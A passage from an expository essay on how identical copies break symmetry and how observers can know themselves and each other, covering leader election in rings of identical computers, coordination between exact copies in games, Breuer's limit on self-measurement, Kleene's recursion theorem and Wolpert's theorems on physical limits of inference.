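2. Suppose they are all in the same state after some round. In the next round they send the same messages, so they also receive the same messages. They then do the same calculation and finish in the same state again.
3. It follows that they are in the same state after every round. If one of them ever declares itself the leader, they all do.

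Nothing changes if every computer knows the size of the ring or can tell its left neighbour from its right. Letting messages take different amounts of time doesn't help either, because a program that works whatever the delays must also work when they are all equal. The shape of the network does matter. In a row of three identical computers, the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each, so the program can make the middle one the leader.

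Electing a leader is much like naming one of Black's spheres. The computers may know that there are four of them, just as B knows that there are two spheres, and still have no description that fits only one computer.

If the computers don't know the size of the ring, they may not even know that there is another computer. A single computer with its output cabled to its own input receives every message it sends. In a ring of two identical computers, each receives what the other sends, which is the same as what it sends. A deterministic computer therefore has the same history in both cases. The two computers are weakly discernible because each sends messages to the other and not to itself. An engineer who can see the cables can easily see this relation, but neither computer can tell from inside that the other exists, as with the two Napoleons.

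### Breaking the tie with coins

Identical computers can get around Angluin's result by using random numbers. Suppose two of them each flip a coin and send the other the result. If the results differ, the one with heads becomes the leader, and if they match, both flip again. The chance that they still match after k flips is 2^−k, which is less than one in a million after twenty flips. On average they need two flips each, although no fixed number is certain to be enough. Once the results differ, the computers have different memories and are no longer exact copies.

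The coins have to be independent. Most programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value in memory, and if a process forks, the parent and child both have that value. They will draw the same numbers unless one of them gets a new value from elsewhere.

Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* gives a method for larger rings that works in phases and always produces exactly one leader when it stops. At the start of each phase, each of the k computers still in the running becomes a candidate with probability 1/k. Each candidate sends a signal around the ring, and every computer counts the signals. If there is only one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next phase. If there are none, the same k computers try again.

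With three computers, the first phase produces exactly one candidate with probability 4/9, two with probability 2/9, three with probability 1/27 and none with probability 8/27. Since two computers need two phases on average, three need 13/6, or about 2.2. Itai and Rodeh prove that the average approaches about 2.44 phases as the ring grows, so even a ring of a million computers needs hardly more phases than a ring of three. Each phase takes longer in a bigger ring, though, because the signals must travel all the way around it.

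This method requires the computers to know the size of the ring. The signals are all alike, so a candidate can recognise its own only by knowing how many steps it takes to return. If the size is unknown, even coin flips are not enough. In a ring of six, each computer might get the same flips as the one opposite. Each would then receive the same signals as it would in a ring of three, and two opposite computers would both declare themselves the leader. If each computer flips ten coins, the chance that all three opposite pairs match is 2^−30, or less than one in a billion.

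Such accidents become likely in bigger rings. Itai and Rodeh prove that for any program that tries to work out the size of the ring and then stops, there are rings where it almost certainly gives a wrong answer. This is because a long ring has many separate stretches where coin flips can lead a computer to the wrong answer. Suppose each stretch has a one-in-a-million chance that the flips make one of its computers conclude that the ring has three members. With ten million such stretches, the chance that no computer makes this mistake is about 1 in 22,000.

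Itai and Rodeh show that the computers can avoid this even if they know only that the size is at least some number N and less than 2N, for example that it is between 10 and 19. A ring of six can look like a ring of three because six is a multiple of three, and no number from 10 to 19 is a multiple of another in that range.

Itai and Rodeh also have a program that finds the size of any ring with an arbitrarily small chance of error, if the computers don't have to detect when they have finished. Each computer keeps testing and raising its estimate until messages stop arriving. An observer watching all the cables at once can see that no messages are in transit and the program is done, but a computer in the ring can't distinguish this from a delay.

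### Copies that have to act differently

Choosing a leader is one of many tasks where copies have to do different things. Suppose two exact copies of a rescue robot, in matching surroundings, receive the same list of two rooms, red and blue. They can't communicate, and each room needs one robot. Any reasoning that sends one robot to the red room sends the other there too, so their best option is to choose at random. If each goes to the red room with probability p, they split up with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Even then, they succeed only half the time. They can't improve on this by using different probabilities because, as Armstrong (2017) notes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, copies may choose at random, but both will name the same probability.

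If the robots can see that they have failed and try again, the chance of failing k times in a row is 2^−k. If one robot has a 1 painted on it and the other has a 2, and each can read its own number, they can succeed on the first attempt by following the rule that robot 1 takes the red room.

A forum post, *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, uses this difficulty to question superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's term for taking into account that someone who reasons exactly as you do will make the same choice. Superrationality recommends cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, because the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect.

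The post compares two games in which you and an exact copy each choose heads or tails. In one game, you each get a point if your choices match. You can pick heads for an arbitrary reason, such as alphabetical order, and be sure that your copy will too. In the other game, you each get a point if your choices differ. The best you can do is flip a coin, which gives you half a point on average, or nothing if your copy's coin always lands the same way as yours. Yet swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns each game into the other, and in ordinary game theory, renaming the options doesn't change how well the players can do. The post accepts the superrational reasoning in both games and concludes that we should stop expecting such reasoning to lead to a theory as tidy as ordinary game theory.

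Some commenters deny that the two games are the same. One argues that games are equivalent only if the pairing between their options preserves the structure that the players can reason about. The post's author replies that this explains nothing, because what counts as equivalent depends on what one wants to preserve, and the same defense could be given for a claim that the right move in the prisoner's dilemma depends on sunspots.

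A physical example suggests that the commenter has the stronger argument. Two exact copies face each other across a table with two identical coins, one at each end. If they have to take different coins, each can take the one on its left, and they will always succeed. If they have to point at the same coin, they will succeed at most half the time. An ordinary payoff table doesn't record which of one player's options corresponds to which of the other's. That doesn't matter for independent players, but copies will always choose corresponding options unless they choose at random. Unlike sunspots, the correspondence determines what they can achieve.

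Another commenter suggests telling the players their numbers, so that player 1 could choose heads and player 2 could choose tails. The author replies that the players would then no longer be certain to act alike, so the argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma would also fail. This is a real drawback, because a visible number lets the copies act differently in any game, including those where each relies on the other to act the same way. The commenter also mentions traffic lights, which let two drivers avoid a collision without deciding between themselves who goes first. Traffic lights also work by giving the drivers different information, since one sees green and the other sees red.

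The author and a commenter who works on distributed computing also disagree about whether it would help the copies to talk. The author thinks talking would be useless, because each copy could work out what it would say and know it was about to hear the same thing. The commenter replies that the copies could each flip a coin n times and exchange the resulting numbers. The numbers would differ with probability 1 − 2^−n, and the copy with the smaller number could take one role and leave the other role to the other copy. The author is right if the copies' coin flips also match, but if the flips are independent, the commenter is right and talking is very effective.

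### Copies that want different outcomes

The rescue robots agree about what should happen, but copies don't always. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists in different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". They use the same words but support different sides. If each replaced "my country" with the country's name, their words would differ too. Exact copies of one person in identical rooms may be unable to make such a replacement, because any name or description that one copy knows for itself applies equally well to the other.

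Some copies would still agree about outcomes. If they care only about a cause, such as making as many paperclips as possible, or care equally about everyone's wellbeing, it makes no difference to them which copy gets a reward. But selfish copies that each want "everything to me!" would disagree about who should get a single prize, because each wants it to arrive in its own room. Someone who knew every detail of their identical internal states would still need to know which copy was which to say what outcome each wanted.

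Despite this conflict, neither copy can expect to gain at the other's expense if both follow the same strategy. Suppose two selfish copies play the prisoner's dilemma with the traditional payoffs, and each cooperates with probability p. Each can expect 1 + 3p − p² points, which rises from 1 when they always defect to 3 when they always cooperate. If they take their similarity into account, they will cooperate for selfish reasons. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by what it causes, each should still defect, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

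A coin flip is less reliable when the copies are selfish. They might agree to each flip a coin until their results differ, then give the prize to the one with heads. Beforehand, each has the same chance of winning, so each has reason to accept. Afterwards, the loser still wants everything for itself, so it has a reason to break the agreement. Armstrong assumes that agents can generally commit themselves to future decisions, except when their preferences will change, and this exception covers selfish copies.

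*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a forum post about updateless decision theory, lists values that refer to oneself among the field's unsolved problems. The post describes them as not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with these values can have reason to change them. For example, a selfish person who is about to become two people may care equally about both, and would not want either to waste money fighting the other for a prize. Before the copying, this person would have reason to replace "everything to me" with "everything to either of us".

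## An observer inside the system it observes

An engineer who can see the cables can tell whether a ring contains one computer or two, but a computer in the ring may be unable to. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a general limit of this kind, that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The theorem holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system develops.

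A simple example is a world of three bits. One bit is the observer's memory, and the other two are a left and a right lamp, each on or off. This world has eight states, but the memory has only two readings, so each reading occurs in four states. If the observer copies the left lamp into its memory, it can't tell from the reading whether the right lamp is on. If it instead records whether the lamps match, and they do, it can't tell whether both are on or both are off. The observer can sort the eight states into at most two groups, however it uses its one bit.

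### Breuer's proof

An observer with infinite memory could get around this counting argument. Suppose its memory is an endless row of bits and the rest of the world is an endless row of lamps. The observer moves its own bits to the even-numbered places and copies the lamps into the odd-numbered ones. Its memory now holds a complete record of the world as it was a moment earlier, including the memory's own earlier contents. Breuer's theorem still applies, because a lamp could have changed since then without changing the memory.

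The proof makes two assumptions. One is that at least two different states of the whole system leave the observer itself in the same state. The other is that the observer's conclusions are consistent with its own state. For example, an observer whose memory reads 1 can't conclude that the world is in a state where its memory reads 0. The argument then has four steps:

1. Take two states of the whole system, S and T, that both leave the observer with the same reading.
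2. To distinguish them, the observer needs a reading from which it would conclude that S is possible and T is not, and another from which it would conclude the reverse.
3. A reading that allows S has to be the one the observer actually has in S, because its conclusions must be consistent with its state. Similarly, a reading that allows T has to be the one it has in T.
4. But the observer has the same reading in S and T. That one reading would have to both allow T and exclude it, which is impossible.

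These steps don't depend on how the system changes over time. Laws of nature could help the observer only by making some states impossible. If both lamps always had to match the memory bit, the three-bit world would have just two states, and one bit would be enough to tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that in classical physics the limit arises because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the system it belongs to. The first assumption is therefore already close to the conclusion. Beyond counting states, the theorem shows that no amount of memory, and no cleverer rule for interpreting it, makes any difference.

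The theorem still allows an observer to know some states exactly. Suppose a world consists of one memory bit and one lamp, and the observer copies the lamp's state into the bit. If the bit is 1 and the copying worked, the observer can correctly conclude that the bit is 1 and the lamp is on, which is the complete state of this world. But if someone then switches the lamp off, the bit is still 1 and the observer's conclusion is false. The observer can measure the lamp, but its one bit can't also show whether the record is still correct.

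In quantum physics, the limit also applies to correlations. Two particles can be in a joint state where their spins are opposite whenever we measure both in the same direction. In another joint state, the spins are opposite along one direction and equal along another. In both cases, either particle measured on its own gives each result half the time, so an observer consisting of one of the particles would be in the same state in both. Breuer concludes that no observer can measure such correlations between itself and something outside it, although a third party with many such pairs could measure them by measuring both particles in each pair.

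*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* objects to part of Breuer's quantum analysis. It argues that an observer can examine a series of measurements one event at a time, and so may learn more than the overall statistics that Breuer considers. If so, a quantum observer's own state contains more information than Breuer assumed. But his general proof works for any account of the observer's state, provided that two different states of the whole system correspond to the same observer state.

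### What a program can know about itself

Even though an observer can't distinguish all the states of a system it belongs to, a program can still obtain its own complete source code by quining. The same trick works in English. Consider this instruction:

*Write the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out the whole instruction, including the part in quotation marks. They avoid an endless series of quotations inside quotations by using the quoted text twice, first without quotation marks for the first half of the result, then with them for the second half. A self-printing program likewise stores a piece of text and uses it twice.

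The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result in 1938, now called the recursion theorem. It shows that if a program can do something with the text of any program it receives, then some program can do the same thing with its own text. For example, suppose a procedure counts the letters in any program. We write a helper that takes a text, builds the program "run this text with this same text as its input", and passes that program to the counting procedure. Then we run the helper on its own text. It builds the program "run the helper with the helper's text as its input", which is the program that is now running, so the procedure counts the letters of the running program.

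Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses Kleene's theorem to argue that a deterministic system able to run any program can contain a complete theory of itself. He adds that such a system still could not predict everything it will do, because of Turing's result about programs that may never finish.

This doesn't conflict with Breuer's theorem, which is about a system's present state, not its program. Halfway through printing its own text, a program has to keep track of the next letter's position, which isn't in the text. The program could print that position too, but by then it would be working on a later letter.

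### A universe that simulates itself

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) applies Kleene's theorem to an entire universe, which he divides into a computer and its environment. He assumes that a computer can calculate how the universe develops, and that the computer in this universe can run any program and extend its memory without limit. He doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions. He proves that in a universe that does, for any future moment, there is a program that uses the initial state of the environment to calculate the state of the whole universe at that moment, including the state of the computer running the program.

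Simulating a universe from within seems to require an endless series of simulations, because the simulated universe contains a computer that is simulating a universe, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that the outermost computer would have to supply the resources for every level, and concludes that no universe can be simulated from within.

Wolpert avoids the difficulty by having the computer finish after the moment it is simulating, and he proves that it can't finish any earlier. Suppose the computer simulates noon and finishes by noon. Its memory at noon would have to contain descriptions of both the environment and that same memory. The two can't both fit, which is Demski and Garrabrant's point about size. If the computer finishes at one o'clock instead, its memory can have grown enough to hold a description of what it contained at noon.

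In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer reads the initial state of the environment and then only counts until noon. At noon its memory contains that initial state, the count, and a few working details. The computer keeps these and then calculates the state of the environment at noon, which completes its description of the universe at that time. The computer in this description has only been counting and has not yet simulated anything, so there is no regress. Wolpert describes this as a mild form of cheating. He also gives a version in which the computer calculates a series of states, each one after it has passed.

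The objection about resources still holds in a universe with limited memory. A one-bit observer can't hold a full record of a three-bit world's state at any moment, past or present. Wolpert's result depends on a computer that can always add more memory.

The people in a self-simulating universe might be running the computer or being simulated by it, and according to Wolpert, no experiment could show them which. If someone in the outer universe performs an experiment, the simulated person performs the same one and gets the same result. The person outside may notice that the simulation lags behind, but the person inside is watching another simulation that lags in the same way. The two lack even the difference found in Kovarik and colleagues' nested games, where players at each level of a run had watched a different number of simulations.

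Wolpert also says that all these people are equally you, and that asking which is the real one is meaningless. This doesn't follow from the proof. Someone who could see both levels could easily tell them apart, since one person exists only in the memory of the other's computer. They are two people, even if neither can find out which of the two they are.

It is also unclear whether the computer must contain a second person. Wolpert's basic definition of simulation requires only that the final description be correct. A computer might reach it by a mathematical shortcut, without calculating what happens at each moment, just as astronomers can work out where a planet will be in a year without following it day by day. Whether a person exists in a calculation that skips most of that person's life is a philosophical question that can't be answered with the recursion theorem.

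### Checking one's own accuracy

A system may have a correct description of itself and still have no way to check it. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argues that no observer can observe all of its own properties perfectly. He calls observation perfect if the observer gets the right answer whatever state the observed system is in. He treats the yes-or-no answer as part of the observer's state after the observation. He also assumes that for every state in which the observer tests a property correctly, there is another in which it gives the opposite answers.

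An instrument that can perfectly observe whether its own battery is charged cannot also perfectly observe that it is a perfect observer of its battery. If it could, there would be a reversed state in which it observed itself and gave the reading "no". If that reading were right, the instrument would have just made a perfect observation, so the reading should have been "yes". If the reading were wrong, the instrument would not be the perfect observer we assumed. The contradiction resembles the liar paradox, in which someone says "this sentence is false".

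The argument relies heavily on the reversed state. An instrument without a reversed state could always answer "yes, I'm accurate" and always be right. Aerts would reply that the instrument hadn't observed its own accuracy, because it would have given the same answer if it were broken. This reply is reasonable, but it means the argument limits what an observer can verify about itself more than what it can be right about. Aerts allows that a second observer could check the first, although the second would have the same problem with itself.

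In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024), Fields, Glazebrook and Levin reach a similar conclusion from physics. They consider a finite system that is not entangled with its environment, so each has a definite state of its own. The two exchange information only through a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. To make a meaningful measurement, the system needs a reference frame, a physical standard such as a metre stick.

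Their theorem is that a system can't use a reference frame to determine how complex that frame is, how much of the boundary it reads, or what it would do with every possible input. The system also can't use one frame to determine these things about another, and no component of the system can determine them about another component.

The proof compares what a frame can read with what it is made of. A kitchen scale, for example, might have a ten-bit display and thousands of working parts. Fields and colleagues argue that such a frame can read too few bits to count its own parts. A different frame in the same system doesn't read all the same bits, so it can't determine everything the first one does. They add that for classical systems, the theorem follows from Moore's result about unknown machines.

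The theorem makes more sense as a limit on what a system can discover by observing itself. Its counting step can't be about storage alone, because ten bits are enough to write any number up to 1,023, and a program can easily contain its own length. Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have and use self-models, but conclude that a system can't build or test one purely from its own observations, so it has to rely on rules of thumb and outside correction. Adding a component to monitor the others doesn't remove the limit, because the same theorem applies to the monitor.

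### Checking that a copy matches

These results make it hard for an agent to confirm that it has an exact copy. Suppose robots A and B have the same program and may also be in the same internal state. Whatever state A is in, B could be in that state too or differ from it by a single bit. If both cases are possible, A will reach the same verdict in both and be wrong in one.

A cable between the robots helps only partly. Each robot can send the other its memory one bit at a time and compare the incoming bits with its own. They don't need room to store each other's memories, because each only has to keep a note of whether it has found a difference. But a bit that matched at the start may have changed by the end. The note is also part of the robot's memory, and the robots haven't compared their notes. If a fault leaves A with "match" and B with "no match", A's note is wrong because the notes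 differ. The robots could compare the notes too, but each would then have to record the result of that comparison.

A technician can pause both robots and compare their memories, including the notes. The memories don't change during the comparison, and the technician's record is not part of either one, so the technician can correctly record whether the robots match, whatever states they are in. The technician couldn't do this for every state of a system that included the technician, but the system here is only the two robots.

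Robots often don't need this much certainty, and a late or approximate answer is good enough. Suppose each robot saves a snapshot of its memory at noon, and they spend the next hour comparing the snapshots. If the snapshots match, and the robots are deterministic and have received the same inputs since noon, then the robots still match at one o'clock, just as the identical computers in the ring stayed in step. They can't rule out a fault since noon, but they can make another comparison later.

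The comparison can also be much shorter. Each robot could calculate a 64-bit checksum, a number that depends on every bit of its snapshot, and send only that. If the snapshots differ and the checksum mixes their bits well, the chance that the two checksums match is about one in 18 billion billion. Aerts accepts that real observers can be right with high probability.

Approximate measurement can work for physical quantities too. To measure something, an observer has to interact with it, which disturbs it. In Svozil's example, a very light pendulum measures a very heavy one connected to it. In classical physics, we can make the disturbance as small as we like by making the measuring pendulum lighter. Quantum physics sets a minimum, because the two must exchange at least one quantum, the smallest possible amount. That minimum matters when measuring an electron, but not when a robot checks the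 position of its arm.

But a close match is not always enough, because a single bit can change everything an agent does. Suppose A and B each have a billion bits of memory and both play grim trigger. If they agree on every bit except the one that records whether their partner has ever defected, one will cooperate and the other will defect. To predict its copy, a robot has to make sure that the bits relevant to the decision match, and an overall similarity of 99.9999999% doesn't guarantee this. Those bits may be few and easy to check, though. CliqueBot, for example, needs to compare only source code, because both programs start afresh for a single round.

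## Two devices that try to infer each other

A robot predicting its copy's next move needs only the right answer to one question, such as whether the copy will cooperate, rather than knowledge of the copy's whole state. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) studied when one part of a universe can be certain of answering such questions about another correctly. His theorems don't depend on the laws of physics, or on how much memory or computing power the parts have.

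### Setups and conclusions

Suppose a weather forecaster in Greenwich hears one of two questions at ten o'clock, "Will the sky be cloudy at noon?" or "Will the sky be clear at noon?", and answers yes or no at eleven. She is part of the world, so a complete history of the world includes the question she heard, how she set up her instruments and what she answered. Wolpert starts with the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on this set. The setup function, X, gives the device's question and everything else about how it is prepared. The conclusion function, Y, gives its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

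The same two functions describe observation and memory. If the forecaster looks at the sky at noon and answers at one o'clock, she is observing it, and if someone asks her the next day, she is remembering it. The two cases differ only in timing, which isn't part of the definition. A device can also be an instrument, or a person and an instrument together.

A device weakly infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. In symbols, for each value γ of the quantity Γ there must be a setup x such that, in every history where X = x, the device's answer Y is +1 exactly when Γ = γ.

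The standard is low in other ways. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories. Let the quantity being inferred be whether the sky is clear or cloudy at noon. In two histories, one clear and one cloudy, the device has the same setup and correctly answers whether the sky is clear. In the third, the sky is clear, and the device has a different setup and answers no. That setup counts as correctly answering "Is it cloudy?" because no is the right answer in the only history where the setup occurs. The device needn't observe the sky or represent the question it is answering. The low standard makes the impossibility results stronger, because a device that fails it also fails any stricter version.

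### The question a device can't answer about itself

No device can weakly infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees the right answer to "Is your answer to this question no?" Answering yes is wrong because its answer isn't no, and answering no is wrong because its answer is no. In symbols, the setup would require the conclusion Y to equal −Y, which neither +1 nor −1 satisfies.

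Wolpert uses this against Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that a vast enough intellect, knowing every force and position in nature, could predict the whole future. Suppose such an intellect is part of a universe where each state has exactly one possible past and one possible future. We ask it a yes-or-no question at ten o'clock, and it answers at eleven. In some of the universe's possible states at eleven, the intellect answers yes. The laws of physics turn these into a set of states at noon. We ask whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. The right answer is yes exactly when the intellect answers no. More time, a faster computer or even having the right answer in its program wouldn't help, because whichever answer the intellect gives is wrong.

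A second device could answer the question that the first cannot. But the two devices, together with whoever decides which one to consult, form a larger device, and there is a question that this larger device cannot answer either.

A prediction can still allow for its own effects under the theorem. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim to the contrary by Donald MacKay, because engineers have mathematical methods for systems that do this. A navigation app can predict that a road will be busy, account for the drivers who will avoid it after seeing the prediction, and still be right. There is a problem only if every possible answer would make itself false.

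A device can also infer its own earlier answers. Wolpert treats one computer at two different times as two devices, so a forecaster can correctly report at one o'clock what she answered at eleven. The theorem does rule out her inferring an answer while she is giving it.

### Two devices with independent setups

Two devices have independent setups if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. Wolpert calls such devices "distinguishable", a misleading name because the condition doesn't concern whether they can be told apart. Two machines with the same program have independent setups if each can receive any question, whatever the other has received. If a shared cable always sends two machines the same question, their setups aren't independent, even if the machines are very different.

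To infer another device is to infer its conclusion. Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, each hear a question at ten about what the other will answer at eleven. If Ann hears "Will Ben answer yes?", she is right when her answer matches his. If she hears "Will Ben answer no?", she is right when their answers differ. The same rules apply to Ben, and since each of them can hear either question, there are four cases.

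| Ann's question | Ben's question | If their answers match | If their answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Ben answer yes? | Will Ann answer yes? | both right | both wrong |
| Will Ben answer yes? | Will Ann answer no? | only Ann right | only Ben right |
| Will Ben answer no? | Will Ann answer yes? | only Ben right | only Ann right |
| Will Ben answer no? | Will Ann answer no? | both wrong | both right |

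Wolpert proves that two devices with independent setups can't infer each other:

1. If Ann can infer Ben's conclusion, she has a setup that guarantees that her answer matches his.
2. If Ben can infer Ann's conclusion, he has a setup that guarantees that his answer differs from hers.
3. Because their setups are independent, there is a history in which both of these setups occur.
4. In that history, their answers would have to both match and differ, which is impossible.

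It makes no difference if Ann and Ben discuss their questions before they answer. When one hears "yes" and the other hears "no", exactly one of them will be right, whatever they agree to do.

Wolpert also illustrates the theorem with a grid whose squares are possible histories. Each square holds a purple and a yellow particle, both with spin up or down independently. The purple device's setup is the row and its conclusion is the purple spin, while the yellow device's setup is the column and its conclusion is the yellow spin. If the purple device infers the yellow one, the two spins match in every square of some row and differ in every square of another. Every column crosses both rows, so no column has spins that always match or always differ. The yellow device therefore can't guarantee the right answer to either question about the purple one.

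But one of the two devices can infer the other, even if they are copies. For example, suppose two identical light sensors each have a lamp to show their answer and a switch to choose between "Is it light?" and "Is it dark?" If the first sensor faces the second one's lamp and the second faces the sky, the first can infer the second's conclusion however the switches are set, because its surroundings are different. If the second sensor instead faces the first one's lamp, with one switch set to "light" and the other to "dark", no steady state of the lamps makes both answers right. In a real circuit, each lamp takes a moment to respond, so the lamps would keep switching on and off.

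The theorem also applies to one person at two times. Suppose a forecaster will answer one question today and another tomorrow, and any question can follow any other. If she is certain to be able to report today's answer correctly tomorrow, she can't also be certain of predicting tomorrow's answer today.

Three devices in a circle can each infer the next, even when every pair has independent setups. Suppose Ann is asked about Ben's answer, Ben about Cara's, and Cara about Ann's. Each question is either "Will the next one answer yes?" or "Will the next one answer no?" A correct answer matches the next one's answer for the first question and is the opposite for the second. Going around the circle returns us to the original answer, so all three can be right only if none or exactly two of them hear the second question. Any two can hear any combination of questions, but their questions determine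 the third. If all three questions can vary freely, someone will sometimes be wrong.

### Copies whose setups always match

If Ann and Ben always hear the same question, the two middle rows of the table never occur. The proof then fails at the third step, because Ann's matching setup never occurs together with Ben's differing one. Wolpert shows that if each device's setup determines the other's, either both devices infer each other or neither does. They infer each other if their answers match in one shared setup and differ in another.

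Exact copies that receive the same inputs don't meet this condition. If they are deterministic, their answers always match. Both are then right when asked "Will the other answer yes?" but wrong when asked "Will the other answer no?", so neither infers the other.

Two forked processes with the same inputs can still each predict the other from what they do themselves, because they are predicting something different. Suppose two exact copies each choose a move in the prisoner's dilemma and write down whether the other will cooperate. Both notes can be right, because the note and the move are separate outputs. But if each copy instead has to write "yes" or "no" to answer whether the other's note says "no", both will be wrong.

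Two machines with the same program can infer each other if their setups are linked but not always identical. Suppose each has a dial with three positions. In positions 1 and 2 it reports whether the sky is cloudy, and in position 3 whether it is clear. A rod connects the dials so that when one is at 1, so is the other, and when one is at 2, the other is at 3. Both machines observe the sky correctly, so their answers match when the dials are at 1 and differ otherwise. Each machine can therefore correctly answer whether the other says yes, with its dial at 1, or whether the other says no, with its dial at 2 or 3.

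Both machines observe the sky, so they learn nothing about each other by observation. Their success depends on the rod, which guarantees the right answers only for the combinations of positions it allows. We can't infer from it what one machine would answer if someone moved only that machine's dial. Without the rod, the setups are independent and the guarantee is gone. Exact copies depend in a similar way on their surroundings matching. If someone asks only one of them a different question, it can no longer assume that the other will give the same answer.

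### Devices that can set each other up

A device that strongly infers another can put the other into any setup and, at the same time, guarantee the right answer to either question about the other's conclusion. Wolpert compares this to a universal computer, which can run any program on any input. A device that strongly infers another can also infer anything that the other can.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups aren't independent. If they could, the second device would have a setup, D, in which its answer always differs from the first device's. The first device would have a setup that puts the second into D and makes their answers match. The answers would then both match and differ, which is impossible. The contradiction arises even if the second device only weakly infers the first, so no device can weakly infer a device that strongly infers it.

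It follows that a universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others, and it may contain none. Wolpert's summary, that no universe can have more than one strong inference device, is loose, because his theorems allow a first device to strongly infer a second, which strongly infers a third. He jokingly suggests the name "monotheism theorem", and told Plus Magazine that there can't even be two gods who both have perfect memory.

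A device can strongly infer its own copy only if it has infinitely many setups. Wolpert counts two devices as copies if they relate setups to conclusions in the same way, apart from labels. For each of the copy's setups, the original needs one setup that makes their conclusions match and another that makes them differ. If the copy has 100 setups, the original needs at least 200, but it has only 100 because copies have the same number of setups.

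With infinitely many setups, this is no longer an obstacle. In Wolpert's example, the setups are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a device and its copy both answer no in odd-numbered setups and yes in even-numbered ones. The first device's setups 5 and 6 both put the copy into setup 3, where it answers no. The first device answers no in setup 5, matching the copy, and yes in setup 6, differing from it. The other setups work the same way in pairs.

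Wolpert also counts a device at a later time as a copy of itself. So a device can strongly infer everything else at most at one moment, and only if it has infinitely many setups.

### A theory of almost everything

The physicist Philippe Binder summarised Wolpert's theorems in *Nature* in October 2008. According to Scientific American, he suggested that physicists looking for unified laws can hope for no more than a "theory of almost everything". The blog Rationally Speaking (2008) went further and told readers to "call off the search for a theory of everything".

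That conclusion doesn't follow if a theory of everything means a complete set of laws. Wolpert's set of histories already has the laws built into it, and his theorems hold whatever the laws are and however well the inhabitants know them. Laplace's intellect could know every law and still be unable to answer the question about its own answer. Binder's phrase is more reasonable if a theory must also guarantee someone inside the universe an answer to every question about what will happen.

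A guaranteed correct answer is not always knowledge. Suppose a forecaster is asked "Will it be cloudy at noon?" only before clear noons and "Will it be clear at noon?" only before cloudy ones. She could always be right by answering no, without looking at the sky. In his later paper, Wolpert agrees that this isn't knowledge, and proposes that for each possible value of the quantity there must also be a history in which the device correctly answers yes.

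Wolpert keeps the requirement that a knower can answer questions because standard models of knowledge, which lack it, have strange consequences. They can count a rock on the moon as knowing whether it is in sunlight, since its temperature depends on that. They also imply that anyone who knows the product of two huge prime numbers knows the two primes. On Wolpert's account, an agent can know one fact, and know that it implies a second, without knowing the second.

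### Whether knowledge needs a guarantee

A more serious objection to Wolpert's standard is that it is too strict. We would normally say a forecaster knows the weather even if she is wrong once in a million days, but she wouldn't weakly infer it. Wolpert's results on probability show how much the theorem about pairs depends on this strictness.

Wolpert scores a device's accuracy on a question as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, using the best setup for that question, and averages over the questions. A device that is always right scores 1, and one that answers by tossing a coin scores 0. Suppose Ann and Ben each have just two setups, one for each question about the other, and independent coin tosses decide which question each gets. Wolpert proves that the product of their two scores can't exceed 1/4.

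Each row of the table comes up a quarter of the time. Both forecasters can be right in the first and last rows, but only one can be right in each of the middle rows. So at most 6 of the 8 answers, or 75%, are right, which makes their average score at most 1/2. The product of their scores is therefore at most 1/4. If Ann is always right, Ben is right at most half the time.

But the middle rows may be rare. Suppose both forecasters hear "Will the other answer yes?" 99.4% of the time, and each of the other three rows occurs 0.2% of the time. Ann and Ben compare their questions before answering, then give matching answers in the first row and different answers in the rest. A forecaster who hears "Will the other answer no?" is then always right, and one who hears "Will the other answer yes?" is right about 99.8% of the time. Their setups are still independent in Wolpert's original sense, because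 every combination can occur. He concludes that the theorem about pairs is only "barely true" when probabilities are taken into account.

Wolpert says that strong restrictions return if the setups are statistically independent, meaning that one forecaster's question gives no information about the other's. The product of their scores is then limited to 1/4 if the two questions are equally likely, but it can be much higher if they aren't. Suppose each forecaster independently has a 1% chance of hearing "Will the other answer no?", and they answer as before. Each is always right about that question and right 99% of the time about the other, for a score of 0.99. The product of the two scores is about 0.98, which Wolpert's general formula allows.

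So if being right 99% of the time is enough for knowledge, two devices with independent setups can know each other's answers, as long as the combinations of questions that force one of them to be wrong are rare. Whether it is reasonable to require a guarantee depends largely on who chooses the questions. Wolpert describes weak inference as a test in which a malicious demon may pick any question about the quantity. A demon who could question both Ann and Ben would always choose one of the middle rows, so either Ann or Ben would be wrong every time.

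## What two self-aware devices can ask about each other

A device can answer a question correctly without representing the question. Suppose a box lights a lamp whenever the air is at exactly ten degrees. The lit lamp means yes, but nothing in the box records which question it answers, and someone who found the box without its label might take it for a smoke alarm. Weak inference, the guarantee of right answers that Ann and Ben were trying to achieve, doesn't require this record. Wolpert points out that even a scientist who misreads a display would meet the definition, as long as a fault in the instrument always cancels out the mistake.

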